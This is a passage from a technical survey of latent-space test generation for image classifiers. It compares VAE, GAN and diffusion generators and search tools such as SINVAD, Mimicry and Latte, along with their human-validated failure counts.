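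Each of the four rules has trouble with such images. A generator trained on few crossed sevens may not make any. If it does, their codes may lie in a low-probability region of the prior, and their reconstruction probability is likely to be low because the decoder was trained on few crossbars. Li and colleagues point out that an unusual image can come from a low-density part of the training distribution even when the distribution hasn't shifted. The score can't separate a rare 7 from a malformed one, because both are improbable.

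The classifier's own confidence is not a reliable way to decide which images are legitimate. Li and colleagues show that a classifier is often unsure about ordinary images and sure about foreign ones. For instance, it was hard to use the classifier's uncertainty to distinguish photographs with several correct ImageNet labels from foreign images. Discarding every image the classifier is unsure about would also discard many of its failures.

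The seed rule works best, but only for styles that somebody has thought of. For example, a tester can collect twenty crossed sevens, encode them, check that the reconstructions keep the crossbar, and accept nearby codes however low their likelihood.

For the other rules, the tester can at least measure how many legitimate images are rejected, and should report this rate separately for each class and for every rare style with labelled examples. The images used to set the threshold should resemble what the search produces, so smudged and half-formed digits from the generator are better than clothing. If people label a few hundred of them, spread over the range of scores, the labels will show where recognisable digits become scarce. Usually, rare digits and smudges will have the same scores in a middle band. People should judge the images in that band, since any automatic cut-off there will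 either admit smudges or discard the unusual digits that the search was meant to find.

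## Searching the latent space for misclassified images

With a generator g and a rule for the accepted set, the tester can search for a code z and a class y for which the classifier f gives the wrong answer, f(g(z, y)) ≠ y. Nearly every tool turns this into a single number to minimise:

J(z) = F(f(g(z, y))) + λ P(z)

F is low when the classifier gives a wrong answer or is close to giving one. P is low when the code stays near its starting point or in a typical part of the latent space, and λ sets the weight of P. If the generator is a VAE's decoder, which takes no class as input, y is the seed's label.

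J doesn't include the true label of the new image, because no program can compute it. Changing a 4 into a 9 therefore lowers F just as well as finding a 4 that the classifier misclassifies, and it may be easier when the classifier is good. P counters this only by keeping the code from moving far.

### Following the gradient

The search that Song and colleagues published in 2018 follows the classifier's gradient, so it needs the network's weights. Their generator is an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN). It takes the desired class as an input, and during training a second classifier, c, learns to name the class of both real and generated images. To find a 4 that f labels as a 9, the search minimises

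L(z) = −log f(9 | g(z, 4)) + λ₁ L₁(z) − λ₂ log c(4 | g(z, 4))

The first term falls as f gives class 9 a higher probability. L₁ is the penalty described in the previous section, which is zero while every coordinate stays within ε of its value in a random starting code z⁰. The last term favours images that the auxiliary classifier c still labels as 4s, in the hope that c and f make different mistakes. If any wrong class is acceptable, the first term uses the wrong class to which f currently gives the highest probability.

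The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw z⁰ from the prior and set z = z⁰.
2. Run the generator and the classifier, compute L, and work backwards through both networks to get its gradient with respect to z.
3. Move z a short way downhill, and repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
4. Keep the image if the classifier now gives the wrong label. Otherwise draw a new z⁰ and start again.

Two coordinates are enough to follow this by hand. Suppose that near a certain 4 the classifier hesitates only between 4 and 9, and that its log-odds for 9 are

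s(z) = 1.5 z₁ + z₂ − 2

At z⁰ = (0.5, −0.2), this gives s = −1.45, so the probability of a 9 is 1/(1 + e^1.45) = 0.19. The first term of the loss is −ln 0.19 = 1.66, and its gradient is −(1 − 0.19) × (1.5, 1) = (−1.22, −0.81). The penalty L₁ is still zero, and the example leaves out the auxiliary classifier. With a learning rate of 0.5, the code moves to (1.11, 0.21), where the probability of a 9 is 0.47.

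Both coordinates are now more than ε = 0.1 from their starting values. With λ₁ = 1, the penalty adds 0.5 to each component of the gradient, which becomes (−0.80 + 0.5, −0.53 + 0.5) = (−0.30, −0.03). The next step leads to (1.26, 0.22), which is a candidate failure because the probability of a 9 there is 0.53.

Most of the movement was in z₁, because the classifier's output depends on it most. But if changing z₁ closes the gap at the top of the 4, the classifier should depend on it, and the new image may be a genuine 9. The arithmetic would be the same whether the new image was a genuine 9 or a misclassified 4.

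This search would have failed if each coordinate could move by at most 0.1, because s could rise by at most 0.1 × (1.5 + 1) = 0.25. But real codes have many more coordinates. With 100 coordinates and an average weight of 1.25, moving each by 0.1 in the favourable direction raises s by 12.5. Song and colleagues use this argument to explain why a search close to z⁰ finds so many errors.

### What the human labellers accepted

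Human labellers confirmed the intended digit in 86.6% of the 10,000 images that misled the weaker of Song and colleagues' two certified MNIST classifiers, and in 88.8% for the stronger one. They confirmed only 48.3% and 57.3% of the 1s, but more than 80% of every other digit. A 1 is little more than a single stroke, so there may be few ways to change it enough to mislead a classifier without making it look like something else.

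The MNIST attacks did not use the auxiliary classifier c. The paper's appendix lists λ₂ = 0 for all of them, so only the generator's class input and the penalty L₁ helped keep the images in their intended classes. Song and colleagues used the classifier's loss term on SVHN and CelebA, with a weight of 100, but didn't compare runs with and without it. The term may be a weak safeguard, since AC-GAN training already rewards the generator for images that c labels as intended.

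The weaker classifier was certified to misclassify at most 35.0% of images, but both classifiers' certificates cover only real digits with each pixel changed by at most 0.1. Moving a pen stroke sideways by one pixel changes the pixels at its edges by up to 1, ten times that limit.

Larger pixel changes can also defeat these classifiers, but they are easier to see. Song and colleagues raised the limit for a standard pixel attack to 0.31 for one classifier and 0.2 for the other, which brought its success rates to 86.0% and 83.5%. They then showed people pairs of images, one real and one made to mislead the classifier. People picked out the pixel attack's image in 92.9% and 87.6% of the pairs, and the generated image in 76.8% and 78.2%. The generated digits therefore looked more natural, but people still identified them far more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

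Song and colleagues trained the generator on all of MNIST, including the test images, because they assumed that an attacker could collect plenty of data. The classifiers were trained only on the training images, so the generator could have learned handwriting styles missing from their training data. The stronger classifier was 98.2% accurate on ordinary test images, so the generator could have copied only about 180 test errors, too few to account for 10,000 varied results. Still, testers should keep the test set out of the generator's training data if they want to know whether a search finds failures beyond those in the test set.

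The search against the certified classifiers took 100 gradient steps per attempt, so 10,000 images required at least a million forward and backward passes through both networks. The actual number was higher because failed attempts start again from a new latent code, but Song and colleagues don't report how many attempts failed.

### Evolving a population of codes

Many testers can't see inside the classifier they have to test. SINVAD, the tool that Kang and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs only the predicted label for its main search. It starts from a real test image x₀ and gives every new image x a fitness, where lower is better:

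fitness(x) = ∞ if the prediction is the same as for x₀, and |E(x) − E(x₀)| otherwise

E is the VAE's encoder, so the second case measures how far the image has moved from the seed in latent space. The goal is to find the nearest image with a different prediction.

A genetic algorithm minimises the objective. It encodes the seed and makes a population of codes by adding standard normal noise to the seed's code. It then decodes every code, runs the classifier on the images and selects the fittest codes. To make new codes, it joins the first part of one parent's code to the last part of another's (crossover), then applies a small random mutation. The algorithm also resets some coordinates to the seed's values and limits mutation to the coordinates that seem to matter, which speeds up the search considerably.

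The infinite value doesn't help the search find a misclassification, so the search depends on the first population already containing some. In the MNIST model, adding unit noise to all 400 coordinates moves a code by about √400 = 20, the typical distance of a code from the centre of the prior. The search therefore starts far from the seed and works back towards it.

SINVAD's search ends at the classifier's decision boundary, where the two most probable classes are nearly tied. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, measured the gap between the two highest class probabilities. On MNIST, it averaged 0.06 for SINVAD's images and 0.996 for the real test images. On ImageNet-32, a version of ImageNet reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, it averaged 0.04 for SINVAD's images and 0.20 for the real ones.

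They also showed such images to people. They took 100 seed images from MNIST and 100 from a similar set of handwritten letters. From each seed, they made one boundary image with SINVAD and two with well-known pixel attacks, using the same pair of classes each time. About 300 people per dataset rated from 1 to 5 how much an image looked like each of the two classes. An image counted as confusing if the two ratings were close. SINVAD's image was the most confusing for 55% of the digit seeds and 58% of the letter seeds. The two ratings added up to 6.12 for SINVAD's digits and 6.24 for real ones, so the images were not confusing merely because they resembled neither class.

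Kang and colleagues take this confusion as evidence that the latent space resembles the space of realistic images, since a search through realistic images can't fool a good classifier with hidden noise. Their inference is reasonable, but these images are of little use to someone collecting failures. A person can't confidently label a digit that is half 4 and half 9, so it isn't a legitimate input, and the classifier's uncertainty about it isn't an error. Maryam and colleagues' human check of a VAE search also supports this view.

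SINVAD can also estimate how easily a classifier confuses two classes. If the fitness is infinite unless the classifier predicts one chosen class, the search often fails, and the share of attempts that succeed serves as the estimate. Kang and colleagues tested this by swapping some training labels between classes that are hard to confuse, such as 0 and 1. While at most 10% of the labels were wrong, the rise in the success rate correlated at 0.88 with the share of wrong labels, compared with 0.53 for the test error rate. On ImageNet-32 the correlations were 0.83 and 0.45. This use depends less on individual images, because although some of them have surely changed class, that affects the success rates before and after the swap alike.

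### Searching for uncertainty

*Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2020) uses a conditional VAE, whose encoder and decoder both take the class as an input. A tester can specify the class to generate, such as the digit 4, so each image has an intended label without needing a seed image. A second VAE, trained on the latent codes of the first, reduces the mismatch between the prior and the codes of real images.

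Their search looks for a code u on which the classifier is uncertain. They estimate the uncertainty by running the classifier several times with different neurons switched off (dropout) and measuring how much its output varies. If σ(u) is the result, the quantity to maximise is

C(u) = w₁ (e^σ(u) − 1)/(e^σ(u) + 1) + w₂ Σ_i e^(−u_i²)

The first part rises from 0 towards 1 as the uncertainty grows. The second is highest at the centre of the prior and should keep the code plausible. The search uses particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of codes moves through the latent space and each code's path depends on its own behaviour and the group's.

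Byun and colleagues compared this with drawing codes at random from the prior and keeping every misclassified image. Both methods ran until they had 1,000 misclassified images, and human checkers then removed the images that were unrealistic or didn't match their label.

| | MNIST, search | MNIST, random | FashionMNIST, search | FashionMNIST, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,324 | 300,256 | 3,617 | 12,128 |
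| Computing time | 17 min 50 s | 5 min 42 s | 23 min 13 s | 6 min 57 s |
| Valid failures | 310 | 663 | 542 | 687 |

The search needed about ninety times fewer digits than random sampling to find 1,000 misclassifications, but it took longer and produced fewer than half as many valid failures. Checking a digit took 1.7 seconds on average. Including that time, each valid failure on MNIST took 8.9 seconds to find with the search and 3.1 seconds with random sampling. On FashionMNIST, where checking took 2.0 seconds, the times were 6.3 and 3.5 seconds.

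Both parts of the objective probably contributed to the poor result. A classifier ought to be uncertain about an image halfway between a 4 and a 9, so maximising uncertainty leads towards ambiguous digits. The plausibility term is also too weak for codes far from the centre. A coordinate at u_i = 2 contributes only 0.02, so moving it to 5 barely changes the term, even though the move lowers the log density under the prior by 10.5 nats. The search can therefore push a few coordinates far outside the usual range as long as the others stay near zero.

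Random sampling did well because the classifier misclassified about one in 300 generated digits. If the rate were one in 30,000, random sampling would take more than nine hours to collect 1,000 misclassifications, and a search might well be better even though a smaller share of its images are valid. Random sampling is still simple enough to try first, because it needs only the predicted labels, whereas the search needs to switch off neurons inside the classifier.

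Byun and colleagues' generator was too poor for images more complex than MNIST digits. Its FID was 8.8 on MNIST, 91.5 on CIFAR-10 and 157.7 on a set of airport runway images, and they generated no tests for the last two. Later tools use stronger generators and work on photographs.

### Mixing the codes of two classes

*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) presents Mimicry, a method that lets the tester choose which two classes' boundary to search for. Mimicry starts from an image of one class and blends in features of the other. It needs the classifier's class probabilities but not its weights.

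The generator is a StyleGAN, a type of GAN that first converts the random code z into an intermediate code w. This code has several layers, which feed into the generator at different stages. In StyleGAN2, the first three layers mostly control shape and perspective, the next four control texture and smaller structures, and the last ones mostly control colour. Mimicry works as follows:

1. Generate an image of the starting class, say a 5, and call its code w_0. If the classifier gets it wrong, draw another.
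2. Find the class with the second-highest probability, say 6, and generate an example of it with code w_g.
3. Mix the codes layer by layer, w′ = κw_0 + (1 − κ)w_g, with a separate weight κ for each layer.
4. Generate the mixed image, run the classifier on it, and let an evolutionary optimiser adjust the weights.

The main objective compares the probability of the starting class, p_a, with that of its strongest rival, p_b:

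balance = |p_a − p_b| / (p_a + p_b)

Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35 give 0.22, and equal probabilities give 0. A second objective rewards mixing weights that differ from earlier ones, so the optimiser doesn't converge on a single blend. The rival class may change during the search if another boundary is closer.

Testers should keep the misclassified images that step 1 discards, because each is a candidate failure found with a single prediction. Mimicry's search for boundary images uses far more predictions. Weissl and colleagues allowed 15,000 per boundary image, or 1.5 million per dataset for ten images in each of ten classes.

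They compared Mimicry with SINVAD and DeepJanus, which edits vector drawings. On average, Mimicry's images were closest to an exact tie between two classes, although on MNIST its lead over SINVAD was within chance (p = 0.28). They also counted how often the starting class was no longer among the two most probable classes, which means that the search had wandered off to some other boundary:

| | MNIST | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (ten classes) |
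|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 7% |
| SINVAD | 1% | 5% | 23% | 30% | 59% |
| DeepJanus | 2% | 13% | 28% | – | – |

SINVAD's results from 2020 thus hold up on simple digits but not on photographs. The table doesn't separate the effect of the search method from that of the generator, and SINVAD's VAEs were at a disadvantage against StyleGANs on complex images. Weissl and colleagues also asked about twenty people per dataset to name every class they could see in ten images from each tool, and report that Mimicry produced the largest share of valid images.

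The useful images lie between the classifier's boundary and the point where people stop seeing the starting class. Suppose a single weight κ falls from 1 to 0, turning the 5 into a 6, and people stop seeing a 5 at κ = 0.5. If the classifier switches to 6 at κ = 0.7, it misclassifies every 5 between 0.7 and 0.5. If it also switches at 0.5, the image on its boundary is ambiguous rather than misclassified. The tester should therefore continue slightly past the classifier's boundary and check whether the image still clearly shows the starting class.

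The separate layers could help here. If changing only the colour layers moves a picture of a car to the classifier's boundary between cars and trucks, the picture still has the shape of a car, and a person would probably label it as one. Blending the shape layers is more likely to produce something between a car and a truck.

### Many directions from one seed

Latte, a tool from June 2026, does without an optimiser. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, encode a seed and then choose *anchors*, real images from other classes. The line from the seed's code to an anchor's code has ten equal segments, and Latte moves three of them:

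z_new = z_seed + 0.3 (z_anchor − z_seed)

Each anchor gives one direction and one new image, so a seed can have thousands of variations. The generator is a vector-quantised VAE (VQ-VAE), which replaces each part of a code with the nearest entry in a codebook learned during training. Duan and colleagues argue that this keeps the result close to real images. But realistic parts can still combine into an unfamiliar image, such as the left half of a 4 joined to the right half of a 9.

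The tool needs only predicted labels. A computer can process the images in large batches because no image depends on the result for an earlier one. Duan and colleagues compared the tool with SINVAD and Mimicry, using 100 correctly classified seeds and 10,000 new images per seed. Drift is the distance between the seed and the new image, as measured by DINOv2, a general-purpose image network.

| | SINVAD | Mimicry | Latte |
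|---|---|---|---|
| Changed predictions, MNIST | 322 | 2,451 | 2,982 |
| Changed predictions, ImageNet | 942 | 5,614 | 6,137 |
| Seeds with at least one change, MNIST | 32% | 99% | 100% |
| Seconds per 10,000 images, MNIST | 11.8 | 38.3 | 8.7 |
| Seconds per 10,000 images, ImageNet | 68.4 | 214.3 | 53.7 |
| Average drift, MNIST | 0.135 | 0.159 | 0.112 |

The paper doesn't make clear whether the counts are totals or averages per seed, so they are better for comparing the tools than for estimating a rate. The tools also use different generators, so the comparison is between complete systems. Mimicry searches for images that the classifier scores equally for two classes, so many of its images may not quite change the prediction.

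Latte's lead in speed is easy to believe, because it takes one step where the others take many. Its lead over Mimicry in changed predictions is less certain. For LeNet-5, another MNIST classifier, the main comparison lists 2,875 changed predictions for Latte and 2,314 for Mimicry. A separate experiment on step sizes gives more than 4,300 for Latte with the same classifier and step size, so Latte's two results differ by far more than Latte and Mimicry do in the main comparison.

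The larger problem is that nobody checked whether the altered images still belonged to their original classes. Duan and colleagues count every changed prediction as a failure, though they acknowledge that such changes need not be errors. A digit moved 30% of the way towards one of another class may itself have changed class. Low drift makes this only somewhat less likely, since an open 4 and a 9 can differ by a few pixels.

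In a second experiment, Duan and colleagues used Latte to generate 10,000 MNIST images and counted those on which two classifiers disagreed. The classifiers are 99.04% and 98.67% accurate, so they can disagree on at most 2.3% of the ordinary test images, but they disagreed on 27.6% of Latte's. This suggests that Latte's images are unusual. Either Latte is very good at finding hard digits, or many of its images are no longer clearly digits. Only human labels could show which explanation is right.

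A longer step increases both the number of changed predictions and the uncertainty. Beyond three or four segments, the number of changed predictions levelled off while the drift kept increasing, and beyond five, the images looked more like the anchor than the seed. Neither Duan and colleagues nor Weissl and colleagues compared their tools with random sampling from the same generator, the method that outperformed Byun and colleagues' search.

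### Noticing when a search has gone wrong

The easiest fault to detect in a search is that it keeps returning the same image. Byun and colleagues reject a new code if it lies within a set distance of an earlier one with the same label. This assumes that different codes give different images, which is false for a VAE with collapsed coordinates. It is safer to measure the distance over the active coordinates only, or between the images. If many starts still lead to nearly identical images, the tester can strengthen the penalty for leaving the starting code or use more varied seeds.

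Drift across the true class boundary is harder to detect numerically, but a second, separately trained classifier can provide some evidence of it. Song and colleagues took images that had fooled one robust MNIST network but that people had confirmed showed the intended digit, and ran five other classifiers on them. Each classifier labelled between 77.1% and 95.1% of the images correctly. So another classifier will often give the intended label when a failure is real, and if both classifiers label an intended 4 as a 9, there is a fair chance that the image has become a 9.

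Whether the two classifiers agree should decide only the order in which people look at the images. Some of the confirmed failures also misled other classifiers, and an error that several networks share is likely to be among the more important ones. Discarding every image on which the two agree would remove these shared errors.

Reconstructing an image with the generator can also cause a misclassification before the search begins. Kang and colleagues measured a ten-class ImageNet classifier at 67.4% accuracy on real images and 32.6% on the same images reconstructed by a simple VAE, so it misclassified the reconstructions of at least half the images it had originally classified correctly. With a much larger VAE, accuracy was 59.5%. A tool that starts from real images and counts every changed prediction would report these errors as failures of the classifier. To prevent this, the tester can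 first decode each seed's latent code and start the search only if the classifier labels the reconstruction correctly.

That check doesn't cover artefacts that appear as the code moves away from the seed. Gradient search is probably the most exposed to them, because it will follow any pattern in the generator's output that shifts the classifier's score, including faint textures that no pen would leave. Blurring the final image very slightly is a quick test. If the right label comes back while the digit looks the same to a person, the error probably depended on fine texture rather than the handwriting.

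## Choosing between variational autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models

The choice of generator turns on six properties, and no design is best on all of them.

| | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Blurry on photographs | Sharp | Sharp |
| Share of the input distribution covered | Broad, but fine detail blurs away | May omit whole kinds of image | Broad, but depends on the training images |
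| Code for a real seed | From the encoder | Only by a slow, unreliable search | Approximate, by adding noise to the image |
| Likelihood | Lower bound | None | Lower bound |
| Latent space | Small and smooth | Small, fairly smooth | Often very large |
| Time per CIFAR-10 image | 2.5 ms | 1.7 ms | 1,900 ms |

The times are from the benchmark by Maryam and colleagues, who used a single graphics card. Likelihood matters least, since it proved a poor guide to which images are legitimate. An encoder matters more when the search starts from labelled seeds. A GAN has no encoder, so the tester has to look for a code whose image resembles the seed. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) found that existing methods for finding such a code failed on generators with many layers, so testers usually start a GAN search from random codes.

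### Precision, recall and missing images

FID, the usual score for generated images, combines sharpness and variety in one number, so it can't show whether a generator omits part of the data. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) measures the two separately. *Precision* is the share of generated images that fall within the range of the real ones. When it is low, the tester has more unrealistic images to discard. *Recall* is the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones, and if it is low, no search will reach some kinds of real image.

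To define "within the range", they convert every image to a feature vector φ with a pretrained network. Around each reference image φ′ they draw a sphere that reaches its kth nearest neighbour in the same set, at distance r_k(φ′). An image is within the range if

‖φ − φ′‖ ≤ r_k(φ′) for at least one φ′

They use k = 3 and 50,000 images from each side.

Suppose each seven is described by one feature, the length of its crossbar. Four real sevens have lengths 1, 2, 3 and 9, four generated ones have lengths 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, and k = 1. Each generated seven has a sphere of radius 0.5. These spheres contain the real lengths 1, 2 and 3 but not 9, so recall is 0.75. Every generated seven falls inside a real seven's sphere, so precision is 1.

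The example also shows a weakness of the measure. The real seven of length 9 is 6 away from its nearest neighbour, so its sphere extends from 3 to 15, and a malformed seven anywhere in that interval would count as realistic. Sykes, Simon and Rabin (2024), in *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models*, put most versions of the measure into one framework and identified the sources of their known faults.

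FID can be misleading. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that BigGAN, a large GAN for ImageNet, had quite good FID for lemons and broccoli but very low recall. Real pictures of lemons vary little, so a generator can miss much of that variation and still produce images that are close to the real ones on average.

*On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) gives two likely reasons why GANs omit parts of the data. A discriminator of limited size can't in general detect the omission, and GAN training may approximately minimise KL(model ‖ data), which hardly penalises it. For example, if crossed sevens are 0.5% of all digits, and a model reproduces the other digits perfectly but never draws a crossed seven, this divergence is −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats.

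A VAE maximises a lower bound on the likelihood, which favours a small KL(data ‖ model). If the training data include sevens with a crossbar, this divergence is infinite for a model that gives them zero probability, so a VAE must give some probability to every kind of training image. The experiments in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) support the common belief that VAEs make poorer images than GANs but leave out less of the data. But a VAE's probability includes the decoder's pixel noise, so it can give crossed sevens some probability even when the decoder's mean images, which testers use, lack the crossbar.

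To find which objects GANs leave out, Bau and colleagues used a network that assigns each pixel to one of 336 object classes. They ran it on 10,000 generated and 10,000 real scenes and compared the average area of each class. A GAN trained on churches generated too few people, cars and fences. For three GANs trained on bedrooms, Bau and colleagues also calculated a distance similar to FID from these areas. The distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Even StyleGAN generated too few doors, wardrobes and people.

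They then tried to reproduce individual photographs by searching over the input to the generator's later layers. These layers can make every image that the whole generator can make, and others besides, so if they can't produce a fence, the whole generator can't either. The search reproduced the GAN's own images almost perfectly, so its failures on photographs are unlikely to be due to a poor search. The missing objects were left out of the reproductions rather than distorted. For example, a photograph of a church with people in front of it became a clean image of a church without people.

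If a generator never produces a certain object, searching its images cannot reveal failures that depend on that object. Suppose a classifier labels a church as a stadium whenever a crowd stands in front of it, and 3% of real church photographs show a crowd. These photographs add three percentage points to the classifier's error rate on churches. If the generator never produces people, no search will find these errors, however long it runs. Yet the generator's precision stays the same, and its recall may fall by only 0.03.

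The tester can at least count how often the styles known to matter appear among the generated images. If 5% of real sevens have a crossbar, sixty generated sevens should include about three. A generator that matched this rate would produce none only about 5% of the time (0.95^60).

### One search with three generators

The 2024 benchmark by Maryam and colleagues is the most direct comparison of the three designs. They ran the same genetic search with each on five tasks: MNIST, SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10, and the teddy bear and pizza classes of ImageNet. They trained a VAE for each dataset, and a small conditional GAN for each dataset except ImageNet, where they used BigGAN. For the diffusion model, they adapted Stable Diffusion 1.5 to each task with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains only a few weights added to a frozen network.

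Each run began with 100 seeds and dropped those that the classifier got wrong. For every image, the search computed

fitness = probability of the intended class − highest probability of any other class

which is negative when the classifier is wrong. From a population of 25 codes, it kept the ten with the lowest fitness and produced new ones by crossover and Gaussian noise. It doubled the noise whenever the best fitness stopped improving, and clamped each code to the range of values that the generator normally uses. It stopped at the first misclassification or after 250 rounds. The larger starting noise was a thousandth of the range of code values, and the smaller a ten-thousandth.

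A total of 364 people recruited online judged the images. Two of them looked at each image and either picked the class it showed or marked it as outside the task. The table gives the counts at the larger step, except for the last column, which gives the final count at the smaller step.

| Task | Generator | Usable seeds | Candidate failures | Legitimate | Label kept | Label kept, smaller step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
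| MNIST | VAE | 99 | 99 | 73 | 36 | 2 |
| | GAN | 99 | 96 | 67 | 42 | 5 |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 87 | 35 | 12 | 6 |
| SVHN | VAE | 66 | 66 | 26 | 8 | 7 |
| | GAN | 84 | 83 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| | Diffusion | 95 | 95 | 22 | 4 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 39 | 39 | 12 | 4 | 5 |
| | GAN | 69 | 69 | 22 | 5 | 4 |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 87 | 54 | 37 | 29 |
| Teddy bear | VAE | 14 | 14 | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| | GAN | 85 | 85 | 71 | 23 | 23 |
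| | Diffusion | 87 | 87 | 82 | 46 | 39 |
| Pizza | VAE | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| | GAN | 99 | 99 | 86 | 44 | 36 |
| | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 73 | 63 | 65 |

On MNIST, 36 of the VAE's 99 candidates were confirmed failures. On CIFAR-10, the classifier misclassified 61 of the VAE's seeds, so most were unusable before the search began, and the VAE produced only 4 confirmed failures. The diffusion model had 87 usable seeds on the same dataset, and 37 of them led to confirmed failures.

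On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model's count was 37 and the GAN's was 5, a ratio of about seven. Maryam and colleagues report a lead of up to 32 times, but 32 is the difference between the counts. They also report that GANs produced up to seven times as many label-preserving images on the simpler datasets at the larger step. No ratio between those counts exceeds four, though the GAN did produce seven more such images than the VAE on SVHN.

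The diffusion model's advantage on photographs is far too large to be chance. The order on digits is much less certain. A lead of 42 to 36 on MNIST means little with 100 seeds per generator. On SVHN, the GAN found the most failures at the larger step, 15, but the diffusion model found as many at the smaller step. Maryam and colleagues saw no clear evidence that larger steps damage labels across all generators. That is fair overall, but the diffusion model's confirmed failures on SVHN fell from 15 to 4 with the larger step.

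The counts also leave out images on which the two assessors disagreed, which were probably the ambiguous ones. The 26 MNIST images missing from the VAE's legitimate column therefore include some that only one assessor rejected.

The benchmark compares complete systems that differ in more than model type. The GANs and the diffusion model received the intended class for every image, while the VAEs had no class input and started from real test images. Stable Diffusion had also been trained on a vast collection of web images before CIFAR-10. A stronger VAE might have done better on photographs.

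On teddy bears, the VAE's search averaged 1.4 rounds, against 6.6 for the diffusion model and 26.4 for the GAN. Maryam and colleagues attribute this to the VAE's smoother latent space. The VAE's poor images are at least as likely an explanation, because the classifier mislabeled 86 of its 100 seeds before any search, and the other 14 may already have been close to failing.

### Failures per hour

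The benchmark gives each generator the same number of seeds, but a tester usually has a fixed amount of time. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion search averaged 14.2 rounds of 25 images per seed. At 1.9 seconds per image, that is 11 minutes per seed. The whole search took about 16 hours and found 37 confirmed failures, or one every 26 minutes. The GAN search found 5 in about 77 seconds, or one every 15 seconds.

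People would have to check about 14 candidates per confirmed failure with the GAN, compared with two or three with the diffusion model. At about two seconds each, roughly the checking time Byun and colleagues measured, this adds less than half a minute per failure. So the GAN might find more CIFAR-10 failures per day, if a much longer run keeps finding new kinds of failure. The benchmark didn't test that, and a GAN with low recall may soon produce the same kinds again. The diffusion model could also be faster if it made images in batches.

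On MNIST, finding a confirmed failure took over an hour with the diffusion model and about a second with the VAE.

Training times are harder to compare. On MNIST, training took 6 minutes for the VAE, 9 for the GAN and 405 for the diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, all three took between six and eight hours. BigGAN took fifteen days on ImageNet, whereas fine-tuning Stable Diffusion took half an hour, but only because the model was already pretrained and had to learn just two classes.

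### Truncation and guidance

In a VAE, β trades detail for well-behaved codes, and changing it means training again. GANs and diffusion models have controls that a tester can adjust after training. For a GAN, the usual one is truncation, which pulls each code w towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Truncation has no effect at ψ = 1 and makes all images of a class nearly identical at ψ = 0. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues confirmed that stronger truncation (lower ψ) raises precision and lowers recall, which reaches zero at ψ = 0.

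Truncation removes rare features fastest. Suppose a GAN draws a crossbar only when one normally distributed coordinate is more than two standard deviations above its mean, which happens in 2.3% of sevens. At ψ = 0.6, the coordinate before truncation has to be more than 2/0.6 = 3.3 standard deviations above its mean, which happens in 0.04%. Crossed sevens become about fifty times rarer, although the average seven looks better. *Understanding Deep Generative Models with Generalized Empirical Likelihoods* (2023) also shows the loss in a statistical comparison with real ImageNet data. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, a version of BigGAN scored 1.74 without truncation, 1.96 at ψ = 0.8 and 2.32 at ψ = 0.6.

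In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) measured how truncation affects a search for failures. They mixed the codes of two classes in a StyleGAN, as Mimicry does, and used a binary search to find the smallest mixture that changed the prediction. For each setting, they collected 25 such images and asked two annotators whether each was a valid example of its starting class. They measured diversity as the average LPIPS distance between pairs of accepted images, which compares the images' features in a neural network.

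| ψ | MNIST accepted | MNIST diversity | CIFAR-10 accepted | CIFAR-10 diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 44% | 0.194 | 52% | 0.424 |
| 0.9 | 48% | 0.224 | 52% | 0.404 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 0.215 | 64% | 0.400 |
| 0.7 | 56% | 0.190 | 60% | 0.406 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 0.152 | 68% | 0.383 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 0.143 | 64% | 0.338 |

On MNIST, acceptance rose from 44% (11 of 25 images) without truncation to 80% (20 of 25) at ψ = 0.6, while diversity fell by about a fifth. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests because 0.6 was the best of several settings. The general trend is believable, but the data don't establish that 0.6 is better than 0.5 or 0.7. On FashionMNIST, people accepted 92% of images even without truncation, so truncation had little room to raise acceptance.

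Merabishvili and colleagues also tried an adaptive version, which lowers ψ only for seeds that fail an automatic quality check. On MNIST it needed 161 seeds to produce its 25 images, compared with 455 at a fixed ψ of 0.6, and its accepted images were the most diverse of all, at 0.252. But on CIFAR-10 it needed 255 seeds, compared with 118 at a fixed ψ of 0.5. Their "fault rate" is the number of accepted images divided by the number of seeds, so it measures how efficient the search is, not how often the classifier fails.

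Guidance does a similar job in diffusion models that take a prompt. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt (e_p) and once without it (e_0), and combines the estimates:

e = e_0 + s(e_p − e_0)

When s = 1, the result is the estimate made with the prompt. A higher s exaggerates the prompt's effect, which makes the class clearer but the images more alike.

Maryam and colleagues used a guidance scale of s = 3.5 to make the seeds and 1.4 during the search. They wanted varied seeds and stable labels during the search, but their own description of guidance implies using the lower value for the seeds and the higher one for the search. The low value during the search may have caused some of the diffusion model's images to lose their intended labels. It may also have caused some of the misclassifications, because the same noise gives a different image at 1.4 than at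 3.5. The best guidance scale for testing is still unclear, and an experiment like the truncation study would help to find it.

### Describing the test in words

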